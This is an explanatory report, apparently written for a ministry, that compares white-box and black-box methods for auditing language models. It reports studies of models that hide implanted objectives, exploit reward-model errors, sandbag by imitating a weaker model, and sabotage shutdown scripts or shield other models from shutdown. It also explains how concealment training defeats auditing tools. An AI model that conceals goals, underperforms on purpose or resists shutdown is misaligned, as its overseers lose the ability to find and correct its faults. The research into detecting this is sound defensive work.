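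The hardest models to audit were those trained on transcripts and then with KTO, where the average success rate was 22.2%. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best tool beat it by only 2.1 percentage points. If a model has learned a behaviour from examples and has also learned to conceal it well, none of the tools in AuditBench helps much.

The white-box tools were an SAE, the logit lens, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering vector. Their average effect also depended on the training:

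| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Documents** | SFT | 46.9%, up from 40.2% |
| **Transcripts** | SFT | Less than 1 point different |
| **Documents** | KTO | 3.5 points worse |
| **Transcripts** | KTO | 3.8 points worse |

These averages slightly understate how well the better tools did, because they include steering towards honesty, which did badly everywhere. In the first row, steering scored 11 points below chat alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. That is a real improvement, but far below the 86.6% for scaffolded text completion on the same models.

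SAEs did help in one case. A model trained on documents and then with SFT was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The default agent found this in one of 16 runs, compared with eight when it had the SAE. The active latents had labels about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy and found that the model opposed regulation of AI in particular. But the agent succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion.

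There are two plausible explanations for why the SAEs did so little elsewhere. Goodfire trained them for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct before the hidden behaviours existed, so they may have no latent for what the later training added. The agent also couldn't choose which prompts to run them on. The SAE, logit lens and oracle tools always returned results for the same 50 general prompts, while the scaffolded tools accepted hints and ran new prompts each time. The effort of building the SAEs doesn't explain the result, because the agent received them already trained and labelled.

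Commenters on the blog post disagreed about how much these results count against white-box auditing. One sees them as meaningful evidence against it, because the training against confession targeted only black-box attacks and so should have given white-box tools an advantage. Another replies that the results mostly count against these particular tools. The second reading seems fairer because AuditBench used fixed prompts, and an SAE has a better chance of finding the hidden behaviour when a tester runs it on conversations that already look odd.

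### Why good evidence often doesn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. They collected each tool's output on a fixed set of prompts. A judge who knew the true behaviour then decided whether the output pointed to it. Some tools did well on this test but gave the agent little help, which they call the tool-to-agent gap.

Often the agent didn't use the tool. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. With prefilling, it often started the reply with words the model would probably have written anyway, so it learned nothing new. The helper model in a scaffolded tool solves this problem by writing the varied inputs itself.

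A tool can also distract the agent from better methods. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as the default agent, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Agents with the summaries found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the default agent, but they found a concern for animal welfare in 37 runs instead of 60. Steering towards honesty caused a worse problem, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have.

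The hardest part is going from evidence to the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAE found latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are a good clue if you already know about the cheating. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never set the kind of task that would have exposed it. Another model becomes more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this behaviour, but agents mistook it for sycophancy (flattery or undue agreement).

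A score from a judge who knows the answer is therefore a poor guide to a tool's usefulness. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. For now, the ministry could decide in advance how many prompts to run with each tool, and have two people read the results separately before comparing theories.

### The 2025 auditing game: internals or training data?

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested human auditors in an earlier experiment, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden objective. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a second model that scores replies in place of human raters. Marks and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They trained Haiku on synthetic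 documents describing all 52, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. Haiku also started exploiting the other five, which suggests it had learned to do whatever it expected reward models to score highly. It had also learned not to reveal this objective.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. The table gives the time each team spent before discovering that the model knew about the invented errors:

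| Team | Access | What worked | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Weights, training data, SAEs | An SAE latent that led to the documents | 1.5 |
| **2** | Weights, training data, SAEs | SAE latents and prefilling | 31 |
| **3** | Weights and training data, no SAEs | Prefilling, then a keyword search of the data | 10 |
| **4** | Chat and sampling through an API | Nothing | More than 70 |

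At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, the first team's search cost $150, and the fourth team spent over $7,000 without finding the answer. These figures leave out the cost of the SAEs, which the first two teams could train before the game began.

The three successful teams all had the training data, and the fourth did not. About 450 of the 4.5 million text sequences in that data were documents about the invented errors, and finding one of them was almost enough to solve the game. The third team also had the weights but never used them, so success did not depend on access to internals.

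The first team found the synthetic documents by running the model on the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." One of the SAE latents active on that sentence responded most strongly to passages about errors in reward models, and those passages came from the synthetic documents. Marks and colleagues later entered the same sentence into a semantic search, which uses a small separate model to find texts with similar meanings, and one of the synthetic documents was the 20th closest match. Because this search did not use the audited model, the SAE may have served the first team mainly as a way to search the training data.

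SAEs also worked in some cases where semantic search failed. One was a conversation in which the model added chocolate to a recipe without mentioning reward models, and another was the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Of the 83 latents active on more than 90% of these markers, two were about errors in reward models, even though the users had asked ordinary questions. This is better evidence that an SAE can reveal information inside the model. But the researchers already knew the answer when they ran the tests, so the tests don't show that a team would have noticed those two latents among the 83.

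The fourth team could have succeeded with black-box methods. In later tests, the model revealed key information about the errors in 11.4% of continuations of plain text about a strangely behaving assistant. It did so in only 1.2% of conversations where it also wrote the user's messages. At a rate of 11.4%, the chance that at least one of 20 continuations contains the clue is

$$1 - (1 - 0.114)^{20} \approx 0.91$$

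Auditors can still overlook evidence of a hidden behaviour after a method produces it. The third team sampled text from the model with an empty prompt and got a few long passages that briefly mentioned the errors, but overlooked those mentions. The fourth team had different access from the others, but its members also came from outside Anthropic and had one day less for the second part of the game. With only four teams, the experiment can't separate the effects of access, skill and luck.

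Bricken, Wang and colleagues got round the shortage of teams by having an automated agent play the same game many times (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, 2025). The agent could chat with the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools. It won 13% of the time, often losing because it settled too early on a wrong idea. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Just four independent runs would have given a 43% chance of at least one success, so the agents probably made many of the same mistakes.

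Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. This suggests that internals and training data each contribute something, and that internals are useful even to an auditor who has the data. However, the researchers developed their agent on this same game, so its success rate may be higher than it would be on a new one. A later section covers what natural language autoencoders found in this model.

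If the ministry fine-tuned the grader itself, it has the fine-tuning data and can search that data in an afternoon, long before it could train an SAE. If it bought a finished model, it is realistically in the same position as the fourth team.

### When the model hides an ability

In the experiments so far, the right prompt makes the model do something odd. A sandbagging model performs worse on a test than it could, so its outputs may look like those of an honest but weaker model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest set up to see whether investigators could detect sandbagging.

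One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The sandbagging models performed better when the prompt contained a secret password or format, which proved that they were capable of doing so. The other three were benign, but two of them had odd habits designed to arouse suspicion. The investigators could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model they knew to be honest. For the first 160 person-hours, they could use prompts, transcripts and probes but could not train the models. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also use training.

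| Model | Truth | Verdict without training | Verdict with training | Deception probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cedar** | Sandbags on many tasks | Honest | Sandbagging | Correctly high on many tests |
| **Oak** | Sandbags on hacking puzzles only | Sandbagging | Honest | Failed its checks, so not used |
| **Baobab** | Honest, overuses double negatives | Sandbagging | Sandbagging | False alarms |
| **Maple** | Honest, sometimes switches language | Sandbagging | Honest | False alarm |
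| **Yew** | Honest, a disguised copy of the small model | Sandbagging | Sandbagging | No clear alarm |

The investigators got one of five verdicts right after the first phase and two after the second. In the first phase they relied mostly on black-box methods and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Cedar had learned to match the small model's output probabilities, so its wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. Yew's outputs looked suspicious to them, although Yew was just the small model with extra layers that did nothing. They expected the five models to be more capable than the small one and treated any weakness as a sign of sandbagging.

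Changing the prompt didn't help either. The investigators hoped some prompts would raise the scores of sandbagging models in particular, but some honest models improved more than Cedar.

The probes did better. They learned to distinguish statements written under instructions to be honest from those written under instructions to be dishonest, and their scores were clearly raised on Cedar. The investigators didn't trust the probes enough to act on this, with some reason, because the probes gave false alarms on two of the three honest models, Baobab and Maple. Baobab's double negatives and its habit of repeating multiple-choice options triggered them. Maple's scores were high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not compared with a larger, more varied set.

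These counts are far too small to give a false-alarm rate, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. But even a moderate rate can make a detector nearly useless when sandbagging is rare. Suppose that one model in 20 sandbags, and that a probe flags 90% of those and 30% of honest ones. The share of flagged models that really sandbag is then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.3} \approx 0.14$$

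About six in seven accusations would be wrong.

Other white-box methods had the same weakness. The investigators didn't use SAEs during the game because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, Taylor and colleagues ran Goodfire's ready-made SAEs on the two sandbagging models and found active latents about programming errors, hedging and refusal. But on the same tests, the most active latent in the original Llama 3.3 70B was labelled as refusing unethical requests, although the model hadn't refused anything. An investigator could easily have mistaken that for a sign of sandbagging. Adding random noise to the weights sometimes restored a hidden ability, but it also sometimes improved models that weren't hiding anything.

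Fine-tuning on a single correct answer worked best. It raised Cedar's scores sharply, which is how the investigators caught Cedar sandbagging. They ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking puzzles, where it later raised the score by about 35 percentage points. But it also raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points. A ministry that only wants to know what a model can do should therefore use this kind of training, and needn't decide whether the model was hiding anything. The method requires at least one correct answer, and a model that sandbagged for reasons of its own might respond differently.

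Concealment accounted for much of the difference in results. In a trial game with simpler models, the same investigators caught one of two sandbaggers with black-box methods and made no false accusations. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it. A human working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and cleared both benign models.

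### Are implanted behaviours realistic?

The main objection to all these experiments is that researchers planted the behaviours. Training on one narrow subject can leave traces inside a model that are unusually easy to read. A fault that emerges gradually from ordinary training might leave no such traces, so white-box tools might do worse on real models than on model organisms.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this by implanting the same behaviour in several ways. They trained 61 versions of two models, each with about a billion parameters, to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. Within each group, they adjusted the training until the versions showed the quirk about equally often, so that no version would be easier to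 read just because its quirk was more obvious. They then ran white-box tools on prompts unrelated to the quirk.

The results depended heavily on the training method. With an activation oracle, an investigator model identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in the directly trained models. The researchers also made another 96 models by distillation, in which a clean model learns from the replies of one that already has the quirk. For these, the average fell to 16.3% when the teacher had itself been trained to have the quirk, and to 5.6% when the teacher had learned from pairs of better and worse replies, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). The researchers suggest that the original training texts have an unnatural style that leaves a trace, which a student doesn't pick up from ordinary-looking replies.

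They also tried to imitate how a quirk might arise naturally, by adding examples of it to the preference data that one of the models had originally learned from. The oracle's success rate on these models was 10.8%. The submarine quirk was harder to read when the examples came from synthetic data.

AuditBench used transcripts and synthetic documents, but neither of these harder methods. Its white-box results are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how well white-box methods find faults that arise naturally. There is no simple way to correct for this. Mixing unrelated text into the training data, which should make it more realistic, clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The ranking of training methods also varied by quirk and by model.

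The success of text completion on models trained on documents shows that black-box results have a similar problem. Szablewski and colleagues don't show that black-box tools would do better on their harder models. They didn't try scaffolded tools, and an investigator who saw only the models' replies to unrelated prompts almost never found the quirk.

Implanted behaviours could also be harder to detect than real ones. Cedar's activations did raise the deception probe's scores, but Taylor and colleagues point out that training a model to imitate a weaker one may not give it a robust concept of itself as deliberately underperforming. Sandbagging might be easier to detect, from written reasoning or with a probe, in a model that had to work out when and how to do it. None of the quirks in *The Model Organism Lottery* involves deception, so its results provide little evidence about this possibility.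 Its models are also very small, and its best results came from comparing each one with a version that lacked the quirk, which an auditor often doesn't have.

Anyone who offers the ministry an auditing tool with a good success rate should be able to say how the test models were trained. The ministry can also run its own trial if it has the weights of its grader. It could implant a harmless quirk in several copies of the grader, training some on transcripts and distilling others from a DPO-trained teacher, and mix them with copies that have had only ordinary extra training. The auditors would then have to find the quirks and recognise which copies have none.

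## Explain a behaviour you have already seen

Suppose the ministry's grader gives a very low grade to a harmless proposal for shared flood warnings, and does so again when an official resubmits it. The ministry already has the prompt and the reply, and wants to know what caused the grade. Black-box methods suit this task well because anyone who can send prompts can change a suspected cause and see whether the behaviour goes away. White-box methods have so far added little, with the partial exception of gradient attribution.

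### Test causes by editing the prompt

The procedure has five steps:

1. Turn the behaviour into a yes/no question that a single reply can answer, such as "Is the grade below 20?", and keep that question fixed.
2. Run the original prompt about 30 times and count how often the answer is yes.
3. Write down several possible causes, including dull ones such as the proposal's length.
4. Change one thing in the prompt to test one cause, run the new prompt equally often, and compare the two rates.
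5. Test the rival causes in the same way, since an edit that works may have changed more than you intended.

The repetition matters because chat models choose tokens partly at random, so one normal grade after an edit may be luck. With $n$ replies to each prompt and true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

If both rates are near 50%, the standard error of the difference between them is 13 percentage points with 30 replies each, so a difference of less than about 25 points could easily be chance. With 100 replies each, the standard error falls to 7 points.

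Asking a model for its reasons is quicker, but models often leave out what changed their answer. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) edited the scenarios given to four models and checked whether their explanations mentioned the edit. When the edit removed a cost, 97% to 100% of the explanations mentioned it. When the edit changed how a report was framed, only 20% to 68% did, even though the new framing reversed half to four-fifths of the selected decisions.

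### A worked example: renaming two parameters

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, describe a mistake by Google's Gemma 3 27B. A user had asked it to explain an animation script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, which returns

`Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`

`Math.random()` gives a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, multiplying by 10 and rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 makes the range 2 to 11. Gemma usually went through these steps correctly but then gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 replies.

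An obvious suspect is the name `max`, which suggests an upper limit although the code uses it as a multiplier. An AI agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b` and left the rest of the script alone. The error then appeared in only 1 of 30 replies. The agent also tried other names and tested rival explanations:

| Version of the prompt | Replies with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| **Original names, `max` and `min`** | 87% |
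| **`a` and `b`** | 3% |
| **`a` and `min`** | 17% |
| **`max` and `offset`** | 7% |
| **`multiplier` and `offset`** | 10% |
| **`range` and `offset`** | 20% |
| **`upper` and `lower`** | 57% |
| **Original names, function shown without the rest of the script** | 93% |
| **Original names, with a comment explaining what each one does** | 73% |
| **Original names, with a request to find bugs** | 43% |

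The extra edits improve the explanation a good deal. Neither `max` nor `min` causes many errors alone, so the problem comes from using them together. `upper` and `lower` also cause many errors, so the problem isn't limited to `max` and `min`. The rest of the script makes no difference.

The agent's report is less convincing about the last row. Asking Gemma to find bugs halved the error rate, so what the user asks for clearly matters too. But because the error persisted, the agent concluded that the result refuted the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out bugs in order to seem helpful. Readers of such reports should look at the measured rates as well as the verdicts.

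Karvonen and colleagues also give an example where the written reasoning is wrong about the cause of the behaviour. A user asked Qwen3-8B to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 replies, and the reason in its chain of thought was the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and moving it to the end cut the rate to 4 in 30 replies.

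### What an investigation costs

These examples come from CHIVE, an automated pipeline. It samples 30 replies to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 then reads the replies, flags unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time, and writes the yes/no question for each. An Opus agent tests 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, while a smaller Claude model answers the yes/no question for every reply. Finally, a judge model checks whether each edit changed what the agent intended to change and whether the results support the explanation.

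Karvonen and colleagues estimate that an investigation costs roughly $1–2. Their thorough version averaged $1.90, with $0.20 for screening, $0.96 for the edits and $0.75 for verification by five separate judgements. They think one judgement would probably be enough. With one judgement, the ministry would pay about $1.10, because it already has its odd behaviour and can skip the screening. Using Qwen3.5-397B as the investigator also produced successful investigations, at less than a tenth of the price of Opus.

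These prices exclude the cost of running the target model. With replies of at most 500 tokens, 15 edits produce up to 225,000 tokens. If the ministry's server generates 1,000 tokens a second across a batch of replies, generating them all takes under four minutes and costs about 17 cents at the H100 price used earlier.

The earlier break-even calculation for an SAE assumed $30 for each black-box question and $5 for each SAE question. At $1–2, a black-box question is cheaper than an SAE question, so the SAE never recovers its training cost. Both methods still need somebody to read their output, whether that is the report or the SAE's labels.

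### Do activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs help?

Karvonen and colleagues used their investigations to test three white-box tools. They turned the results into claims that a specific edit would change how often a specific behaviour occurred. They labelled a claim true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had changed the rate by at most 15. The false claims were plausible because the investigating agent had judged those edits worth testing.

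A predictor model then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE for the target model. The table gives the AUC for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Information for the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
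|---|---|---|---|
| **Conversation only** | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| **With activation oracle** | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| **With NLA** | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| **With SAE** | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two of them made Gemini much worse. Karvonen and colleagues looked for a benefit by varying the number of tool calls and token positions, repeating the test on Qwen3-8B, and having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but none of this helped. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026) reports similar trouble on safety-related tasks, although it also reports that the oracles' performance was very difficult to judge.

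The tools failed mainly because they describe what an activation contains but not what depends on what. Their output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among 479 true claims, a judge model found only three where the NLA's text stated that the feature caused the behaviour.

The predictor therefore has to infer the connection, and it can get it wrong. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for a different tool, and changing that default removed the behaviour. The NLA's texts mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor inferred that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and lowered its probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32.

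In another case, Gemma recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The NLA's texts contained no sign of the distinction between models that generate text and models that don't. From this, the predictor correctly inferred that reminding Gemma that a chatbot must reply in ordinary language would change nothing. Overall, the cases where the texts helped the predictor and the cases where they misled it roughly cancelled out.

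Planted behaviours are easier for these tools to explain, because they can show up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. When an ordinary prompt causes an ordinary mistake, the cause is harder to pick out because it is one of many things in the prompt, all of which show up in the activations.

### What the test left out

The predictors could read activations but not change them, so they could not use steering or activation patching. Activation patching means running the model on one prompt while replacing some of its activations with those from another. The restriction was necessary because a predictor that could edit the prompt would simply run the experiment, and one that could edit the activations could come close to doing so. The result is therefore not evidence against white-box methods that intervene. The test also did not include gradient methods.

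Karvonen and colleagues call the test a proxy because nobody needs to predict the result of an edit that they can run for a dollar. The researchers care about questions that no prompt edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. Nobody can check a tool's answer to such a question, so the researchers tested the tools on questions of a similar form whose answers they could measure. Failure on the proxy is a bad sign for the harder questions, but the tools might still do better on them. All the claims in the test concern causes that somebody could edit in a prompt, and testers need white-box tools least for those causes.

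Defenders of these tools often say that the tools suggest hypotheses, which other methods can test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, used NLAs to diagnose odd behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6. In one case the model answered an English prompt in Russian, and they traced this to training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

Karvonen and colleagues checked whether anyone needed an NLA to think of such causes. They gave two older Claude models a short description of the behaviour in each of four published cases and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guessing easier. Still, if a chat model can list the likely causes for a few cents, it is harder to find out which one is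 right than to think of them.

### Train the model to predict its own answers

Karvonen and colleagues also used their claims as training data, training Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict how edits would change their own replies. Both became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, and they misled the stronger models that read them.

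The researchers found no sign that access to its own internal state helped Qwen3-8B predict its own behaviour. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen, it predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well as Qwen did.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) reports the opposite. It describes training Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own conduct in a separate "observer" role that shares its weights. Some questions asked whether the model had changed its judgement to please the user, and others asked how an irrelevant bet would shift its estimate of a number. The observer's average AUC on five tests was 0.907, compared with 0.828 for GLM-5.3, a larger model that read the transcripts, and 0.796 for an activation oracle. Two other large models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the paper presents as evidence that sharing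 weights helps. But GLM-5.3 beat both without that training, so their low scores may have more to do with those models or how they were trained than with not sharing Qwen's weights.

Training an observer makes sense for the ministry only if it expects many questions that it can't answer by running the edit. The ministry would also have to check that the training hadn't changed the grades.

### Pando: is the white-box tool better, or was the prompting weak?

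Finding a cause with a white-box tool doesn't show that the tool was necessary, because the auditor might have got the same answer by starting the model's reply with "The grade is low because". *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder: a white-box tool can look useful only because the black-box method it was compared with was poor.

Researchers built a test that controls how much they can learn by prompting a model. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes/no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields such as brand, price and condition. Each copy learned a hidden rule that used one to four of the fields. A third of the copies also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third were not trained to explain them, and a third learned to give false explanations that named only irrelevant fields.

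GPT-5.1 then saw ten random inputs with the copy's decisions and tried to work out the rule. In some runs it also received the output of one white-box tool, or explanations obtained by prefilling the reply with "yes, because" or "no, because". Another model applied the proposed rule to 90 new inputs, and the score was the share of decisions it predicted correctly.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can add. Let $D$ be the ten examples, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's decision on it. If $\text{Acc}^*$ is the best accuracy that any predictor could reach with the listed information, then

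$$0 \le \text{Acc}^*(D, V, W) - \text{Acc}^*(D, V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

The term $I$ measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision to someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input. If the output reveals nothing new, it can't improve the best possible accuracy. If $I$ is 0.005 in natural-log units, the output can raise that accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. But the limit applies only to perfect predictors. A real auditor may overlook something in the examples, and a tool that points it out will then seem to add information.

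The average accuracies were as follows:

| Information for GPT-5.1 | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ten examples only** | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| **With prefilled explanations** | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| **With RelP** | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| **With plain gradients** | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| **With an SAE** | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| **With the logit lens** | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
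| **With circuit tracing** | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the explanations were true, prefilling did at least as well as every white-box method. When they were false or missing, the two gradient methods added about 3 to 5 points. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing never beat the ten examples alone by more than half a point.

The difference arises because gradients show how strongly a field influences the decision, while the other tools mostly show which fields are present. If the car is a BMW, for example, an SAE latent for BMWs becomes active whether or not the brand affects the decision. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19% in plain-gradient scores, but no more than about 2% in the SAE and logit-lens scores.

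One result makes the gradient methods look less impressive. Zhong and colleagues wrote a simple program that generated 200,000 random rules, discarded those that contradicted the ten examples, and predicted by a vote among the rest. It used nothing from inside the model, yet it scored 77.1% with no explanations and 78.5% with false ones, close to the gradient methods. The program had an unfair advantage because the form of the rules was built into it. But its success suggests that gradients partly make up for GPT-5.1's imperfect use of the examples, which is the problem the paper warns about.

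The test also put the black-box method at a disadvantage, because GPT-5.1 couldn't choose its ten inputs. A real tester can change one field at a time, which reveals much more than random inputs do. RelP's lead was about 10 points with three examples and shrank with more examples. The rules were also artificial, and the models were small.

The most useful result for the ministry may be that RelP was much better at naming the right fields than at predicting decisions. Without explanations, it raised the score for naming fields from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. If the flood-warning proposal is 20 pages long, the ministry can use gradients to choose which passages to edit first, provided it has the model's weights.

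### When a behaviour looks like a motive

Explanations matter most when a behaviour seems to reveal a model's goals. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown script so they could finish a set of maths problems. The sabotage could indicate a drive for self-preservation.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) looked for a simpler cause. The company's interpretability team specialises in model internals, but for this paper it relied on editing prompts and reading the chain of thought. In the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to run a command to get each new problem. After the third call, a message warned that the next call would shut the machine down. If the model obeyed, it could never submit its answers.

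The team ran each version 1,000 times and counted how often the model obeyed at once:

| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| **Original instructions** | 7% |
| **Told in advance to allow a shutdown** | 84% |
| **Told that allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else** | 100% |
| **Same, and told that a newer model will replace it** | 100% |
| **Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task** | 100% |

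The first figure doesn't mean that 93% of the runs involved sabotage, because the team counted any other action as a failure, including an attempt to submit the answers early. The third version also told the model to keep running the command, so it changed two things at once. Even so, the pattern fits the team's explanation that the model had two conflicting instructions and no clear indication of which took priority. The clarified instructions also stopped all resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

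The explanation may not hold for other models or other wording. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports Palisade's larger study of 13 models, some of which interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Clarified prompts from Palisade's earlier follow-up worked less well than Google DeepMind's own prompts when Google DeepMind tried them.

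Commenters on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* objected that the model might reason that a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, but that a clear order might outweigh that reasoning. One of the researchers replied that the edits were meant to find what had a large effect in this test, and that a test so sensitive to wording is a poor way to look for a survival drive.

In the last version in the table, Gemini never resisted after finishing its work. This is evidence against a strong survival drive, because a model that valued its own survival should sometimes resist even then. But a model that resists only to finish its task would also comply at that point, so the edits don't rule out the reasoning that worried the commenters.

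The explanation also does not cover every case of apparent self-preservation. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models protected other models from shutdown. One of the researchers said the prompts did not stress the importance of completing the task. Each new setting therefore needs its own prompt edits to test what causes the behaviour.

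### What prompt edits leave unexplained

A prompt edit can show that a phrase changes a model's answer, but not how the model gets from the phrase to the answer. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) start with an edit known to change the answer and look for how it does so inside the model. They gave two models descriptions of ethical disputes, with or without a suggestion that the person describing the dispute was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 76.2% to 72.6% for a Gemma model. Only 113 of 500 DeepSeek replies and 4 of 500 Gemma replies openly acknowledged the suggestion.

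Im and colleagues then kept the text of a reply fixed and compared the next-token probabilities with and without the suggestion. They trained a small network to edit the activations in a middle layer to make one set of probabilities match the other. For DeepSeek, the edits removed 48% of the difference. The most influential edits were often at the words of the question or at spaces, line breaks and punctuation, rather than at the words that carried the argument. Activation patching in the original models confirmed that these positions accounted for a substantial part of the effect.

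An outside tester could not have learned this from prompts. But the researchers first needed the prompt edit to know which effect to trace. If the ministry only wants to stop the suggestion from affecting grades, it can delete the suggestion and ignore the route. The route matters more if the ministry wants to monitor the effect in new prompts or remove it from the model.

Some causes aren't in the prompt. Editing prompts can show which ones make a model answer in Russian, but it can't confirm that faulty training examples led to the behaviour. To confirm that, somebody has to search the training data or retrain the model without those examples. A model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested is also hard to isolate. The ministry can remove clues that suggest a test, but each removal changes the prompt in other ways.

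A tester who changes only one thing at a time can miss even causes that are in the prompt. Suppose the flood-warning proposal mentions both "China" and "Beijing", and either word is enough to lower the grade. Removing either word alone then leaves the grade unchanged, so the tester wrongly concludes that neither matters. Removing them together as well as separately avoids this mistake.

Rare behaviours need far more replies. If the grader gives the absurd grade only 1% of the time, 30 normal grades after an edit show almost nothing. Even if the edit had no effect, the chance of seeing no absurd grade in 300 replies would be

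$$(1 - 0.01)^{300} \approx 0.05$$

so the ministry needs about 300 replies per edit before a clean result means much. CHIVE avoids this problem by ignoring behaviours that occur less than 30% of the time. Its price of $1–2 therefore applies to frequent oddities, and a rare one will cost more to explain.

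## Detect a known property across many inputs

Suppose the ministry opens its model to the public as a general assistant and expects a million conversations in the first year. It wants to flag every conversation in which somebody asks for help with a cyberattack. The ministry already knows what to look for, and people can label examples of it. The hard part is checking a million conversations cheaply and with few false alarms.

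The black-box option is a monitor, a second language model that reads each transcript and judges whether the property is present. The white-box option is a probe, which reads activations that the assistant computes anyway. White-box methods have their best record on this task. Good probes are nearly as accurate as language-model monitors, and beat one in a recent test, while adding almost no computation per use. SAEs add little, because a probe on raw activations is usually more accurate than a probe on SAE latents.

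### How to build a probe

1. Collect labelled examples with and without the property, including harmless ones that look harmful.
2. Choose a layer by training a probe on several layers and comparing them on held-out examples.
3. Decide how to combine the scores of single tokens into one score per conversation, which is called pooling.
4. Fit the probe's weights.
5. Set the threshold so that the false-alarm rate is tolerable.
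6. Test the probe on data from another source.

Labels can be very cheap if the property is simple. For *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to generate data on 500 concepts. They trained on 144 examples per concept, at less than $0.00006 per example, so the training data for each concept cost less than a cent.

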